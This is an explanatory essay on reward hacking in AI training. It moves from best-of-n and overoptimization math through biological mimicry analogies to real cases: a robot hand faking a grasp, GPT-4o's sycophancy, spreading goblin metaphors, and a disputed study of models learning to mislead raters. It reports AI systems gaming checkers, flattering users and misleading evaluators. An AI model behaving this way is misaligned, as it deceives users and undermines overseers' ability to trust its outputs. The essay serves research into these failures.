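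Unchanged weights don't guarantee that the model is ignorant of its checker, since it could have written some of the candidates with a checker in mind. Wahi gives an example that removes this possibility by leaving out the model altogether. It consists of five outputs with fixed probabilities, true qualities and scores:

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
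| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is roughly right about the three common outputs and much too high for the two rare ones. Output e has the highest score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it turns up at all, which has probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The same reasoning gives the other shares, and from them the average score and quality:

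| n | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e | Average score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 87 | 3% | 62% | 35% | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 139 | 0.3% | 49% | 50% | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True reward starts at 0.3085 and peaks at about 0.68 with eight samples, when most of the winners are the good output c. From 87 samples on, selection does worse than taking a single output at random. Much of the early damage comes from d, a milder exploit than e but seven times as common. Output e's share of the winners passes one half at n = 139, and true reward then sinks towards 0.10. The average score rises throughout, so anyone watching only that score would miss the decline.

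### Overoptimization curves

Rises and falls like this became a standard subject of research after Gao and colleagues measured them in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected outputs with the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one, whose verdicts they called the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

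> R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. They had settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different form, d(α − β log d), and larger reward models or more preference data reduced the damage under both methods.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't make quality fall. Their experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it could measure only the smaller models' errors in copying the gold model, not the mistakes human raters make about what they want.

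A larger experiment by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their idealised model, the gain grows at most as

> √min(K, log M)

up to constants, where K is the permitted divergence and M the number of comparisons behind the reward model. A checker trained on few comparisons contains little information about quality, and harder selection can't extract more than is there. When they varied M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

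The pattern also appears with newer checkers, such as AI judges that apply written rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against such judges. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising to 72%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated faults in the rubric from faults in applying it. Strong AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The rubric left out things that mattered, and applying it more carefully could not correct for those omissions.

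Rise and fall is not the only possible shape. Khalaf and colleagues derive four, according to how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking:

| Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores | As selection strengthens, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| quality rises with score | quality rises with score | keeps improving |
| quality rises with score | quality falls with score | improves, then declines |
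| quality falls with score | quality rises with score | declines, then improves |
| quality falls with score | quality falls with score | declines from the start |

The turning point in the table may lie below n = 1, where it can't be observed. For example, Wahi scores the five outputs with a second checker that overrates the most common one, a, and ranks the other four in order of quality. According to the table, true reward should rise before it falls, but it drops from 0.31 to 0.18 with only two samples.

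Khalaf and colleagues also conclude that the curve can turn only once, but this requires a further condition, such as quality having a single peak across the ranking. Without such a condition, it can turn more than once. For example, a model might produce four outputs with probabilities of 50%, 49%, 0.99% and 0.01%, listed from lowest to highest score, with qualities 0, 1, 0 and 1. True reward rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.06 at n = 500 and rises again to 0.99 at n = 50,000. After one peak, a developer can't assume that true reward has stopped falling, or that a recovery will last.

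### Which errors do damage

Selection responds to differences between scores, so only errors that change those differences can be exploited. A checker that adds 0.2 to every score is wrong about every output but does no harm. Best-of-n picks the same winners because the ranking hasn't changed. In policy-gradient training, the average score also rises by 0.2, so every advantage stays the same.

Few imperfect scores are safe against every possible policy. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on "unhackable" proxies, meaning those that can never increase while the true reward decreases. Apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. A hackable proxy may still work well in practice if training never reaches the policies it misranks.

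Errors near the top of the ranking matter most because selection concentrates outputs there. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses, and that average error over all responses is a poor guide. In Wahi's first example, the checker makes serious mistakes on only 4% of the base model's outputs, so it would appear very reliable in a test on randomly chosen outputs.

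*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts checker errors in policy-gradient training by their effect on learning. If a checker gives a bad output the wrong score, but that score is still below the model's initial average, the output generally won't become more common, so the error is harmless. Some errors help. A mediocre output that is common at the start can absorb probability and delay learning for a long time, and a checker that underrates it keeps the policy from getting stuck there. Giving credit for partly correct answers, however, can do harm if the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. The mathematical results assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple type of policy, but experiments with language models gave some support for the practical advice.

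A model can move further from the starting model, and so incur more of the usual penalty for drift, yet exploit its checker less. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, of which the checker wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. The starting model has an average score of 1/3 and a true reward of 0, so its unearned score is 1/3. Changing the starting probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the model 0.28 nats and lowers the unearned score to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it only 0.013 nats but raises the unearned score to 0.40, because the wrongly scored output becomes more likely.

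Distance does limit how much the average error can grow. Wahi shows that if the checker's errors all lie within a range of width M, a move of D nats can change the average error by at most M√(D/2). Here M is 1, so the smaller move could have added at most 0.082, and it added 0.067. The larger move could have added up to 0.37 but reduced the error instead. Comparing training methods by distance has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, although the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

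### What Goodhart's law leaves out

Goodhart's law implies that errors selection can act on tend to grow, but it can't be used to work out which errors those are. A language model gives almost every possible text some positive probability, so nearly every exploit is possible in principle, including many that no training run will ever sample. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect policy-gradient training over a given period, even with exact gradients. The longer the training, the rarer those outputs must be for the guarantee to hold. Even someone who knew every flaw in a checker could not predict which ones a model will exploit without also knowing what the model tends to write and how many outputs the training run samples.

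Goodhart's law also does not describe what happens inside the model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, try to go further with the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which explains reward hacking by three forces. First, a checker compresses many aspects of an output into one score, so a valid proof and an invented argument may score the same. Second, optimization amplifies the outputs that the checker overrates, especially where a high score is easier to get than real quality. Third, the model and checker adapt to each other over repeated rounds and often develop the same blind spots.

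Compression and amplification amount to Goodhart's law applied to AI checkers, and neither requires the model to represent anything. Compression doesn't make exploits inevitable, because one number can preserve all the distinctions a particular task needs, as Wahi notes.

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that mutual adaptation teaches the model to treat the checker as something to be gamed. They expect exploits to progress from surface features such as length, to shortcuts in reasoning, to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with tests and tools. This doesn't follow from the three forces. Each time developers repair a checker, they change which outputs pass, and selection can produce a new habit just as it produced the old one. A model might also learn to look for the checker's weak points, but only evidence about the model could show that it had.

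Overoptimization curves provide a little evidence on whether policies exploit a reward model by drawing on knowledge of it. If they did, one might expect more capable policies to exploit it more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, with the gold score peaking at almost the same divergence. They believed that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might break down once models became capable of them. The result fits selection without a representation of the reward model in those systems, but they tested only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, so it is a poor guide to the much stronger models that came later.

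## Mimicry in plants and animals

Goodhart's law does not specify what happens inside a model that exploits its checker. Biology has clearer cases. Some butterflies have wings that mislead birds about what to eat, though the butterflies almost certainly know nothing about how birds choose their food.

In mimicry, an organism (the mimic) benefits because an animal (the dupe) mistakes it for something else (the imitated species). When a bird leaves a harmless hoverfly alone because it looks like a wasp, the hoverfly is the mimic and the bird is the dupe. The bird also acts as a checker, since its choices determine which insects survive to breed.

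The English naturalist Henry Walter Bates described mimicry in butterflies in 1862, after years of studying them in the Amazon. Some edible species looked so much like foul-tasting ones from a different family that Bates could not tell them apart until he caught and examined them. Biologists now call it Batesian mimicry when a harmless species gains protection by resembling a harmful or foul-tasting one.

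### How birds' mistakes shape a wing

Suppose the birds in a forest have learned to avoid a foul-tasting orange butterfly. An edible brown species lives in the same forest, and 1% of its members have a small orange patch because of a mutation. Birds catch half of the plain brown butterflies before they can breed, but only 45% of the patched ones, because they sometimes hesitate over the patch. Patched butterflies therefore survive 1.1 times as often. If all survivors have the same number of offspring, and the offspring look like their parents, the ratio of patched to plain butterflies rises by 10% each generation. The patched form becomes the majority after 49 generations.

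After another 49 generations, about 99% of the species has a patch, so birds nearly always choose among patched butterflies. Those with larger or more convincingly placed patches escape more often, and the average wing comes to look more like the imitated species' wing. The process needs variation, inheritance, and birds that err more often on some patterns than on others. It works even if no butterfly has ever seen the imitated species or noticed a bird.

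A mimic's resemblance stops improving when a closer match no longer changes what its dupes do. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) mentions a viper whose tail looks only roughly like a spider but still lures birds. A predator that is moving fast or paying little attention can fall for a poor copy, much as a rater who has only three minutes can.

Mimics can also become too common. Suppose the harm to a bird from eating a foul-tasting butterfly is four times the benefit of eating an edible one. Once more than 80% of orange butterflies are mimics, birds do better on average by eating them again, and orange wings stop protecting both the mimics and the butterflies they resemble. This limit exists because a bird that eats a mimic finds out what it tastes like. A rater who approves a confident wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, and a reward model that developers keep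 fixed during training doesn't change in response to its mistakes. An exploit can therefore come to dominate a model's outputs without triggering the kind of correction that limits mimics.

### Weeds that came to resemble crops

Hand weeding is a closer parallel to human feedback, because the checker is a person. A farmer pulls up the seedlings that look wrong and leaves the rest. The farmer wants grain, but the seedlings have none yet, so the farmer judges them by appearance.

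The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that some weeds had come to resemble crops because farmers removed the ones that didn't. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry. *Vavilovian Mimicry* (McElroy, 2014) reviews the idea and quotes Vavilov on the role of "unconscious selection". Farmers select crops on purpose but also select weeds by accident, often in the same field. As an example, *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes false flax as matching cultivated flax in appearance, seed size and time to maturity.

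The best-studied case is barnyard grass, a serious weed of rice. The common form sprawls along the ground and often has red or purple stem bases. The form that grows in Asian rice paddies stands upright, with green stem bases and compact leaves, and farmers have trouble telling its seedlings from rice. In many respects it looks more like rice than like its near relative. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the weed's genetics, explains the resemblance in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*. Farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand and easily spotted and pulled any plant that stuck out, so over hundreds of generations the plants that blended in survived.

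Chu-Yu Ye, Longjiang Fan and colleagues tested this explanation against the weed's genome in 2019. Fan's *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* says the work began when Fan was breeding rice and wondered why one of the weeds in the paddy looked so much like the crop. In 2017 the team grew more than 800 samples of barnyard grass from across China in an experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, and recorded how rice-like the plants were. They repeated the trial the next year with about 250 samples.

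For the genetic comparison, the researchers sequenced 328 samples from the Yangtze basin. *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (ZJU Newsroom, 2019) reports that these fell into mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups. The mimics were less genetically diverse than the non-mimics and showed signs of a bottleneck, a period in which few plants left descendants. Some regions of the genome also differed sharply between the two groups and showed signs of positive selection. The researchers estimated that the mimics split off more than 1,000 years ago. They connect this with the Song dynasty, when China's economic centre moved to the Yangtze basin, the population grew quickly and demand for rice rose. A fast-maturing rice from Southeast Asia also made two harvests a year possible, and farmers may have weeded harder as a result.

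Fan took the bottleneck as a sign of selection, but by itself it is weak evidence, because the descendants of a few plants that colonised the paddies by chance would also have little diversity. The signs of selection in particular regions of the genome are more convincing, because a chance founding tends to affect the whole genome, while selection acts around particular genes.

Genomes don't show who did the selecting, though. Upright growth might also help a weed compete for light among densely planted rice. Green stem bases are harder to explain unless somebody was looking at them, and the resemblance is closest in seedlings, when hand weeding matters most. Olsen adds that the rice mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States, even though common barnyard grass is a major weed in American farming. Olsen speculates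 that this is because machines do the work that Asian farmers did by hand. This is only one region, and the mimic could have failed to spread there for other reasons.

Fan also asks whether barnyard grass is losing its resemblance to rice now that farmers use herbicides, and whether the resemblance lowers the plant's fitness. If it does, the resemblance should decline once nobody weeds by eye. Otherwise, only chance will change it, and the weed could go on looking like rice for a long time.

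### Checkers without eyes

Some weeds have adapted to a check that involves no perception. Farmers used to separate crop seeds from weed seeds by winnowing, and later by machine. McElroy describes a vetch that grew among lentils and had flat seeds like theirs, although vetch seeds are normally round. Soviet scientists loyal to Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, claimed that these plants were lentils that had turned into vetch. The botanist D. G. Rowlands refuted this in 1959. The plants could not interbreed with lentils, and when Rowlands crossed them with round-seeded vetch, round and flat seeds appeared in the second generation in a ratio of three to one, the usual pattern when a trait depends on two versions of a single gene. A small genetic change had been enough to get the vetch through a sorting process that had no representation of a lentil.

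McElroy wants to extend the term to weeds that resist herbicides, since a resistant weed "looks different" to the herbicide even if it looks the same to a person. This stretches the idea of resemblance considerably, but it makes sense if what matters is that a process sorts plants by a property other than the one farmers care about. A test suite sorts programs in much the same way. McElroy also expects that robots which recognise weeds with sensors could lead to weeds that they mistake for crops.

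Vavilov believed that rye began as a weed of wheat and barley. Its Turkish name means roughly "the plant that torments the wheat and barley". On this account, weeding favoured rye that looked like the crop, while harvesting favoured ears that held on to their grain. Larger grains also helped. When people took wheat and barley to colder places with poorer soil, the rye among them grew better than the crop, and farmers eventually began to plant it on purpose. Part of this is reconstruction, because nobody knows exactly how early farmers weeded. But it makes sense that a weed could become a crop this way, because it had to do more than look like food to pass weeding. It also had to pass harvesting, which came much closer to testing whether it was food.

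### Reasons that no creature represents

Barnyard grass in rice paddies has green stems for a reason, but neither the grass nor the farmers had that reason in mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and its foster parents then bring all their food to it. The chick does not need to know about this benefit, and presumably doesn't. The rationale explains why the behaviour spread, because cuckoos that behaved this way left more offspring.

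Evaluator exploits may have the same kind of explanation as mimicry. A firm answer with invented evidence discourages a hurried rater from looking further, and this may be why training made such answers common. Someone who works out this rationale can easily assume that the model worked it out too, but training may have simply reinforced the answers that raters approved, without the model representing why they worked.

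Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve, defined deception without mentioning intentions, so mimicry can count as deception even if no organism means to deceive. In fireflies, for example, males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and the females answer from low plants. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, give a similar answer and eat the males that come to them. Lloyd's *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965) first reported this from direct observation.

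For Skyrms, the information in a signal is how it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a given bush holds a receptive *Photinus* female, but 90% of answering glows come from such females. A glow then raises the probability of a mate from 5% to 90%. When the glow comes from a *Photuris*, it raises the probability that a mate is there when none is, which Skyrms counts as misinformation. It is deception if the sender regularly gives such signals and they benefit the sender and harm the receiver. None of these definitions requires either insect to have thoughts about the other.

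Artiga and Paternotte also want a definition that covers deception without intention, but they object to basing it on signals, because a stick insect deceives birds without sending them a signal. They also object to definitions of mimicry that require the dupe to notice a similarity. Some spiders lure moths by imitating the scent of female moths, and nothing suggests that the moths compare the two smells. On their definition, a trait is deceptive mimicry if, by partially copying something else, it has the function of causing the same representation in the dupe that the original would cause, but this time a false one. The definition requires only the dupe to represent anything, and a trait's function in biology is usually the effect for which selection kept it.

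Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, a seed that slips through a sieve is not a mimic, because a sieve doesn't represent anything. McElroy would count the seed as a mimic. Artiga and Paternotte's definition suits human raters better, and McElroy's suits automatic tests.

The definition also makes deception depend on history, so two models could produce identical text when only one has a deceptive tone. A confident tone has a deceptive function if training spread it because it led raters to take wrong answers for right ones, even if the model has no information about raters. It has no such function if it spread only because it happened to accompany correct answers, as in the earlier example where the rater did not care about tone.

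### From fixed appearance to tracking beliefs

In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Mitchell sorted animal deception into four levels by how much the deceiver can change its behaviour in response to the dupe.

| Level | What produces the deception | Example | What the deceiver must register about the dupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed appearance | An edible butterfly with a warning pattern | Nothing |
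| 2 | A set response to a particular stimulus | A partridge that feigns lameness when a hunter comes near its chicks | That the dupe is there |
| 3 | Repeating what has worked before | A dog that limps for attention after its paw has healed | How people reacted to the limp |
| 4 | A plan that the deceiver can revise | A person who changes a lie when the listener looks doubtful | What the dupe is likely to believe |

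Barnyard grass is at the first level. A trained model is harder to place, because training can be compared either with evolution or with the way the dog learned to limp. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, point out that natural selection and learning from consequences are formally similar. Neither requires an understanding of why a behaviour works, so the dog can learn to limp from being petted when it limped, without understanding sympathy.

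### Fireflies that answer each prey differently

In some *Photuris* species, a single female can imitate the females of several prey species, answering each male with the signal that suits his species. Her answer must therefore depend on an internal state that varies with the flashes she sees, which is enough to count as representing the male she deceives. That representation could be as simple as a fixed list of flash patterns and matching answers, with no information about what the males want or expect. Selection could have built such a list one entry at a time, because each new answer would bring in extra prey. Her mimicry is at Mitchell's second level.

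Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, note that a mimic needs to reproduce only the parts of a signal that the receiver uses to judge it. They watched *Photuris* females hunt males of one *Photinus* species in a Mexican forest. The females attracted many males, but only 9 of the 92 observations ended in a capture. Males often hovered within a metre of a *Photuris* for several minutes, exchanging signals without coming closer, whereas they fly directly to females of their own species. The *Photuris* females sometimes hid part of their lantern against the surface they sat on, which may have disguised their size.

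Maquitico and colleagues see this as consistent with an evolutionary race in which each side adapts to the other. They do not suggest that the females understand the males. Some females attacked up to six times in a night, but all nine captures came on the first attack. If the females were adjusting their tactics to the males they were attacking, one might expect later attacks to succeed more often. But nine captures are slight evidence, and poor hunters may simply make more attempts.

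### Spiders that vary the signal until it works

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by entering their webs. A *Portia* plucks the silk with its legs and its palps, small appendages near the mouth, and the resident spider feels the vibrations. Some of these signals resemble the struggles of a trapped insect. If a signal gets the right response, *Portia* repeats it; if not, it tries another. Cross and colleagues describe this as trial and error, and it allows *Portia* to hunt many kinds of spider, including some that could kill it. *Extended spider cognition* describes jumping spiders that also adapt their signals to the size of the resident. They provoke small spiders into a full attack, as if on an insect, but coax large and dangerous ones to the edge of the web without setting off an attack.

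To hunt by trial and error, *Portia* has to register how the resident spider reacted to its last signal and keep or change the signal accordingly. *Photuris* doesn't need to do that much, but even *Portia* doesn't need to know why a signal worked or what the resident took it for. This trial and error resembles the selection that produced rice-like barnyard grass, except that it happens within one animal during one hunt.

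Other experiments suggest that *Portia* has richer representations than this. Cross and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between Darwinian creatures, which rely on solutions built in by natural selection, Skinnerian creatures, which learn from the results of their actions, and Popperian creatures, which work out a solution before acting. In one experiment, spiders stood on a tower from which they could see prey lures at the end of one of two walkways. By the time they had climbed down and reached the walkways, the researchers had removed the lures. None had done the task before, but 251 chose the correct walkway and 15 the wrong one. In another experiment, the researchers hid a lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders attacked if a different kind of prey was there when the shutter opened.

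Cross and colleagues conclude that there is a case for calling *Portia* a Popperian creature. The experiments support the view that *Portia* represents where its prey is and what kind it is. They did not test whether *Portia* represents what its prey perceives or believes, which Mitchell's fourth level would require.

Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, discuss a related case. One *Portia* species waits until a larger spider is busy wrapping a captured insect, then crosses the web to attack. The sight of wrapping might trigger the approach, or *Portia* might track whether the other spider is paying attention. Researchers often assume the simpler explanation until someone disproves it. Mikhalevich and colleagues argue that *Portia*'s varied prey and relatively large brain justify starting with the more complex one.

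They also propose testing whether *Portia* starts and stops walking exactly when the wrapping starts and stops. If it does, the simple-cue explanation becomes more likely. This would not fully separate the explanations, because a spider that tracked attention would also move during wrapping. A better test would be to distract the resident in a way *Portia* had never encountered and see whether *Portia* still started walking.

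### How far the analogy goes

The biological cases show that deception can evolve without the deceiver representing the dupe. A mimic can also closely fit a checker's particular weaknesses. The vetch had the one seed shape that would pass as a lentil, and barnyard grass looks most like rice at the age when farmers inspect it. So when an exploit fits a gap in a check very precisely, the precision alone is not good evidence that the model knew about the gap.

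A mimic's appearance cannot prove that no knowledge went into producing it. A plant breeder who wanted to get a weed past weeders could breed it for green stems and upright growth, and the result could look just like the weed that evolved in the paddies. One would have to know the plants' histories to tell them apart.

The analogy is weaker where intermediate forms give no advantage. Barnyard grass could improve by small steps because a slightly more upright seedling was slightly more likely to survive. But a well-camouflaged butterfly that becomes a little more orange may only become easier to see. In a widely accepted account of butterfly mimicry, one mutation with a large effect first produced a rough resemblance, which many smaller changes then refined. That first mutation still has to occur by chance. Some exploits have the same difficulty, since half of a working attack on a test suite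 usually gets no reward.

Mimicry that relies on behaviour alone is also much rarer than mimicry that relies on anatomy. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* finds that, among animals that imitate others to catch prey, only a few species have been consistently documented using behaviour alone. This does not imply that representing a checker is equally rare among language models. A language model has many general abilities before training on scores begins, whereas a spider's lineage had to evolve most of the abilities that such hunting requires.

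Language models also differ from butterflies in where their variation comes from. Birds' avoidance of orange does not make a mutation that adds an orange patch more likely to occur. A language model, however, has been trained on exam advice, marking schemes, complaints about careless reviewers and a great deal of code written to satisfy tests before any checker scores its outputs. This text influences which answers it produces first. A bluff soon after scoring begins may be an accident of style, like the orange patch, or it may already draw on what the model learned about examiners.

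## Observed exploits that seem to need no model of the checker

The simulated robot hand of 2017 had not learned from any text before people began to judge it, so its exploit is the easiest well-known one to explain by selection. Language models' exploits are harder to explain this way, especially when a model replaces the tests that score it. The difficulty depends on how much information about the checker the output required.

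### The hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the source of this case, describes early work with DeepMind on training from human judgement. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. The policy began by acting at random and trained against a reward model of these choices. To teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, the person made about 900 choices in less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

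In the grasping task, the policy only held its hand in front of the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth more easily.

Selection could have produced this exploit in small steps. Random movement sometimes puts the hand in front of the object in the camera's view, and a person will usually prefer that clip to one where the hand is far from the object. After that, any movement that looks a little more like a grasp wins more comparisons, whether or not the hand gets closer to the object. The policy has to register where the hand and the object are, but it needs no information about cameras or viewers as long as the camera stays in one place.

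The reward model represented the rater, but it was a separate network, and the policy got only its scores. Moving the camera after training would have been a good test of whether the policy had learned only a position. If it had, it would have kept the hand in the old place even with the gap visible.

### Flattery that users rewarded

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began withdrawing the update the next day.

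OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape what the models learn. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded such answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

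A small shift like this is enough to change what training selects. If agreeable answers scored slightly below average under the old mix of signals and slightly above it under the new one, training would start reinforcing them instead of suppressing them, without the model having to learn anything new about its users.

The same preference then helped the update through OpenAI's review. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The review was in effect a second round of selection, between whole models, and it also gave too much weight to users' approval.

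A model can endorse a user's anger without representing the thumbs-up button or how that user rates answers, because a general tendency to agree is enough. The model does have to detect that the user is angry, and because the user can also press the button, its behaviour strictly speaking depends on information about its checker. But any useful reply to an angry message depends on the same information. Flattery matched to a user's particular views would require more than that.

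OpenAI's account describes the rewards but not what happened inside the model. It makes selection plausible but doesn't rule out that the model used what it knew about ratings. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### Why the goblins spread

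Another verbal habit provides better evidence, because it spread to places where it earned no reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The company later found that the word was especially common in responses to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality setting, which instructed the model to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

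OpenAI then compared training outputs that answered the same problem with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentioning goblins was therefore a minor exploit, since outputs that did so earned extra reward that OpenAI had intended for a playful personality. The comparison doesn't prove that the word itself raised the reward, because answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout. In that case, the style earned the extra reward and the word only accompanied it.

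OpenAI applied this reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those outputs, they also became more common in outputs written without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Shared parameters could easily produce this pattern. Suppose a model writes "goblin" once in 1,000 words under the Nerdy instructions and once in 80,000 words otherwise. A softmax policy computes each word's probability from a score called a logit, and adding 0.7 to a rare word's logit roughly doubles its probability. If training adds 0.7 to the logit for "goblin" in both settings, both frequencies roughly double.

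A model that used accurate information about the reward would have had no reason to mention goblins to anyone else. The habit explains the same facts without assuming that the model wrongly believed all its checkers liked goblins. It might have believed this, but nothing in OpenAI's account requires it.

The habit may also have passed from one model to the next. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on an earlier model's outputs can pick up a habit by imitation, without encountering the checker that rewarded it. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it launched without the Nerdy setting. This isn't a pure case of imitation, though, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause.

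### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

Goblins don't mislead anyone. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is probably the best-known evidence that ordinary training can produce exploits that mislead people, but other researchers have since challenged much of it.

Wen and colleagues started with two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about stories and one for programming. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained this model with PPO, using either a task-specific reward model that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments or one that had learned from general chat preferences. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests.

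Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the original or the trained model. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that both models got wrong, and how often they misjudged outputs overall.

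| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training | All outputs misjudged, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, while the models' correctness barely changed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often, so the flaws in the training scores seem to have contributed to the rise in false positives.

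Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, trace much of this to what they consider bugs. They found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so it could reward arguments for sounding plausible but had almost no basis for rewarding correct ones. The code also cut the stories given to the policy from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full stories, and it judged the cut version too short to settle 86–88% of the questions. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question was.

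Wen and colleagues replied that they had intended the reward models to be flawed, because real raters often have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer policy model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the score rose, so the result did not meet their definition of reward hacking. The older model or the original prompts therefore seem to have contributed to the original reward hacking, although they attribute it entirely to the missing text.

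The rerun with the general reward model covered only the reading task and did not repeat the human study. Accuracy rose, but the remaining errors could still have become more convincing. In the earlier bluffing example, accuracy on the solvable question rose above 99% while bluffs replaced nearly all the honest failures. To find out whether something similar happens in the corrected experiment, someone would have to show raters the 28% of answers that are still wrong.

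The finding that raters approved more wrong outputs from the trained models still holds. The reading results provide little evidence about RLHF in which the policy and the reward model can read the text, but they fit the selection account well. The policy could not work out most of the answers, and the reward model could not check them, so training had little to reinforce except convincing arguments. That would have happened whether or not the policy had any information about raters.

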